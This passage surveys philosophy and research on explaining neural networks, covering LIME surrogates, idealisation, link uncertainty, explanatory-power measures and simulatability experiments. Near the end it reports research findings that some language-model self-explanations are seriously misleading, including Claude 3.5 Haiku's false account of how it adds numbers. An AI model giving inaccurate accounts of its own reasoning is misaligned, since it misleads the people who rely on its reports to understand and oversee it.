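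A popular method called LIME builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the most similar copies counting most. For Network A near (1, 1), it would find

y = 2 − x1 − x2.

This is exactly right wherever the inputs add up to at least 1, and it correctly shows that raising either input lowers the output. But at (0, 0) it gives 2 instead of 0. If the copies were the four binary inputs, all counting equally, the best weighted sum would be y = 0.5, which wrongly suggests that neither input matters. So the choice of copies determines whether the surrogate is informative or badly misleading.

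Critics say that surrogates like this only rationalise a network's decisions. They compute something different from the network and sometimes disagree with it, so they can't provide much understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because many scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law,

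PV = nRT,

relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No gas is like that, but students who learn the law do understand gases better. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.

According to Fleisher, such deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME can do all three. For a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies, LIME greyed out the unimportant parts of the pictures and left the snowy background visible. LIME's surrogate model misrepresented how the classifier computed its answer but correctly showed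 that the answer depended on the snow.

The gas law also differs from many surrogates in that physicists know roughly when it fails and have a more accurate equation for those cases. A loan applicant who receives a list of "important factors" doesn't know how much the application could change before the list stopped holding. Setting a factor to zero also helps only if the factor makes little difference, and the second surrogate for Network A sets both inputs to zero. Fleisher himself says that simplicity alone is weak evidence for a surrogate, since anyone can make up a simple, false model.

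### Success in place of explanation

Páez also thinks that false surrogates can provide understanding, but he would stop calling them explanations. He recommends aiming for "understandable AI" and judging understanding by what people can do with a system, such as predict, repair, improve or game it. A surrogate then only needs to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while others may need only a small decision tree.

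He is less enthusiastic about counterfactuals like "you would have received the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". People can learn from them how to change an output, but not why it would change. He thinks a decision tree is better because people can follow its other branches to see what would have happened in many other cases.

One of his examples doesn't support his case. Letham and co-workers produced short lists of if-then rules that predict a patient's risk of stroke and are about as simple as the scoring systems doctors already use. Because they learned the rules from medical data, not from a network's outputs, the lists could replace a network but don't help anyone understand one.

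Success is easy to check, but it depends on which cases people try. Someone who wrongly believes that Network A compares its inputs could use it to run a staircase lamp for years without noticing the mistake.

Whether an explanation succeeds also depends on what people want from it. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining a system from the ultimate aim. In a hospital, the ultimate aim may be for patients to accept the most reliable treatment. He cites a conference where participants had to imagine choosing between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. An explanation that persuaded such patients to choose the robot might save lives even if it taught them nothing true about the robot.

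So not every kind of success is a sign of understanding. Correct answers to "what if" questions about unfamiliar cases are a better sign, but we still have little reason to drop the word "explanation". People can use the counting account to answer such questions about Network A because it explains how the network works.

### Is complexity the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan says the main obstacle to scientists using a network to understand the world is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. She argues that the network's complexity and opacity do not prevent this understanding.

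Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of counters occupy a board, and a counter moves whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. People can learn from this that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, even if they don't know how the simulation's code works. To learn whether such preferences did segregate a real city, they need evidence about its residents, and more details of the program wouldn't help.

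Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer in photographs of moles, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, whose links to disease are less certain. A third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers hoped to support a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with that theory. The three networks provide very different amounts of understanding, so their opacity can't account for the difference.

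Räz and Beisbart reply that this is correct only for a weak kind of understanding, such as a better overview of a subject, and that scientists need to know more about the network to understand why something happens. We can state Schelling's rule in a sentence, but nobody can state the function by which a network recognises handwritten digits. Nobody can list its output for every possible input either, since there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white. Scientists who don't know which features a network uses can't rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a model learned from a hospital's records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records showed this pattern because doctors had given the patients with asthma more intensive care.

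Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty. But to discover the problem, somebody had to find out what the model had learned, so understanding the model and establishing its link to the world are hard to separate. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, largely side with Räz and Beisbart about the limits of opaque models. Their example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well but doesn't provide a mechanism for how they fold. But they disagree that scientists must understand how a network works in general, because finding out which information it uses can be enough.

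None of this shows that people can understand a network without looking inside it. Sullivan says that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Her idea of link uncertainty is still useful because a surrogate is a model of the network, so we need evidence that the surrogate resembles the network in the relevant way. That evidence is much easier to collect for a network than for a city.

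### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Boge and Mosig require explanations produced with the help of AI to make predictions that could turn out false and that rival explanations don't share. They are mainly interested in explanations of the world, but they hold explanations of AI systems to the same standard.

The history of scurvy illustrates the danger of untested explanations. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy began to give its sailors a daily ration of lemon juice. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. These failures counted against the theory that any citrus juice cures scurvy, but they made sense once scientists identified vitamin C.

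To measure how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, Boge and Mosig use a formula that Schupbach and Sprenger defended in 2011:

explanatory power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not E)]

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that H would better explain the absence of E. Suppose we have seen Network A's four XOR outputs and think it equally likely that the network counts or compares. We then give it the input (0.5, 0.5), allowing a 1% chance that we misread the output. The probability that the network counts rises to 0.99 if we read 1 and falls to 0.01 if we read 0. The counting hypothesis therefore has an explanatory power of 0.98 for the output 1, and the comparing hypothesis −0.98.

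The same method can help with rival circuits in a large network. For explanations of disease, Boge and Mosig want new experiments in addition to the network's training and test data, because quirks in those data may cause errors in both the network and the explanation.

### Predicting a network's answers

If understanding a network involves answering "what if" questions about it, researchers can test an explanation by comparing how well people predict the network's outputs with and without it. This measure is called simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. Participants first learn about the task and may receive a general explanation of the network. They then see examples with the network's outputs, and perhaps an explanation of each one. Finally, they predict the network's outputs for new examples.

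*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the network's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what Kuorikoski and Ylikoski mean by understanding.

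Forward simulation can be too easy, because an explanation may reveal the model's output. In a small experiment in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts themselves, using 20 samples from each of two datasets, then saw explanations and predicted the model's outputs. The explanations showed how much each concept had contributed to the choice between classes, so participants might have inferred the output from the explanation without learning anything they could apply to another text.

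Early experiments found that explanations had modest effects on how well people predicted a model's output. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues tested heat maps that mark the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. Participants correctly predicted the classifier's output for new pictures 60.7% of the time with the maps and 55.1% without them. In the same year, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used over 2,000 predictions from students to compare five types of explanation. One of these, LIME, raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points for a model that classified rows of a table, but by only about 1 point for a model that classified texts, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

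Páez discusses a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and co-workers in which a system gave participants advice. Explaining the advice with rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided it, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone helped with neither. By Hills's standard, the participants who saw rules could explain the case in front of them but could not apply the explanation to a similar one.

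Experiments with people are slow, so researchers now often use a language model in place of the participant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in model with explanations and another without them, then calculates

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

If the stand-ins score 85% and 80%, the gain is 5 percentage points. The subtraction matters because anyone who can tell cats from dogs can predict most of a good cat detector's outputs without knowing how it works. The most informative test cases are therefore the ones where the network does something unexpected. ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark, used questions designed to bring out differences between language models. On average across all its topics, none of the explanation methods it tested did better than no explanation.

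Explanations that language models give of their own answers have since done better. In 2026, Harry Mayne and co-workers tested such explanations from 18 models on 7,000 altered questions. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictor's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy (going from 80% to 85% would close 25% of the gap). But 5% to 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), research on longer written answers has found that explanations help more with tasks that require skill than with tasks that require knowledge.

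The same paper warns that language models used as stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanations. A stand-in might, for example, answer the question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. Its score then reveals little about whether the explanation would help a person. One safeguard is to test people as well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models make predictions before and after seeing the explanations.

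Even a large gain in people's ability to predict a network's answers wouldn't show that an explanation is true. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would still correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The belief would mislead them only on questions about the inside of the network, such as how the model's answer will change when researchers reverse the features for "ends in 6".
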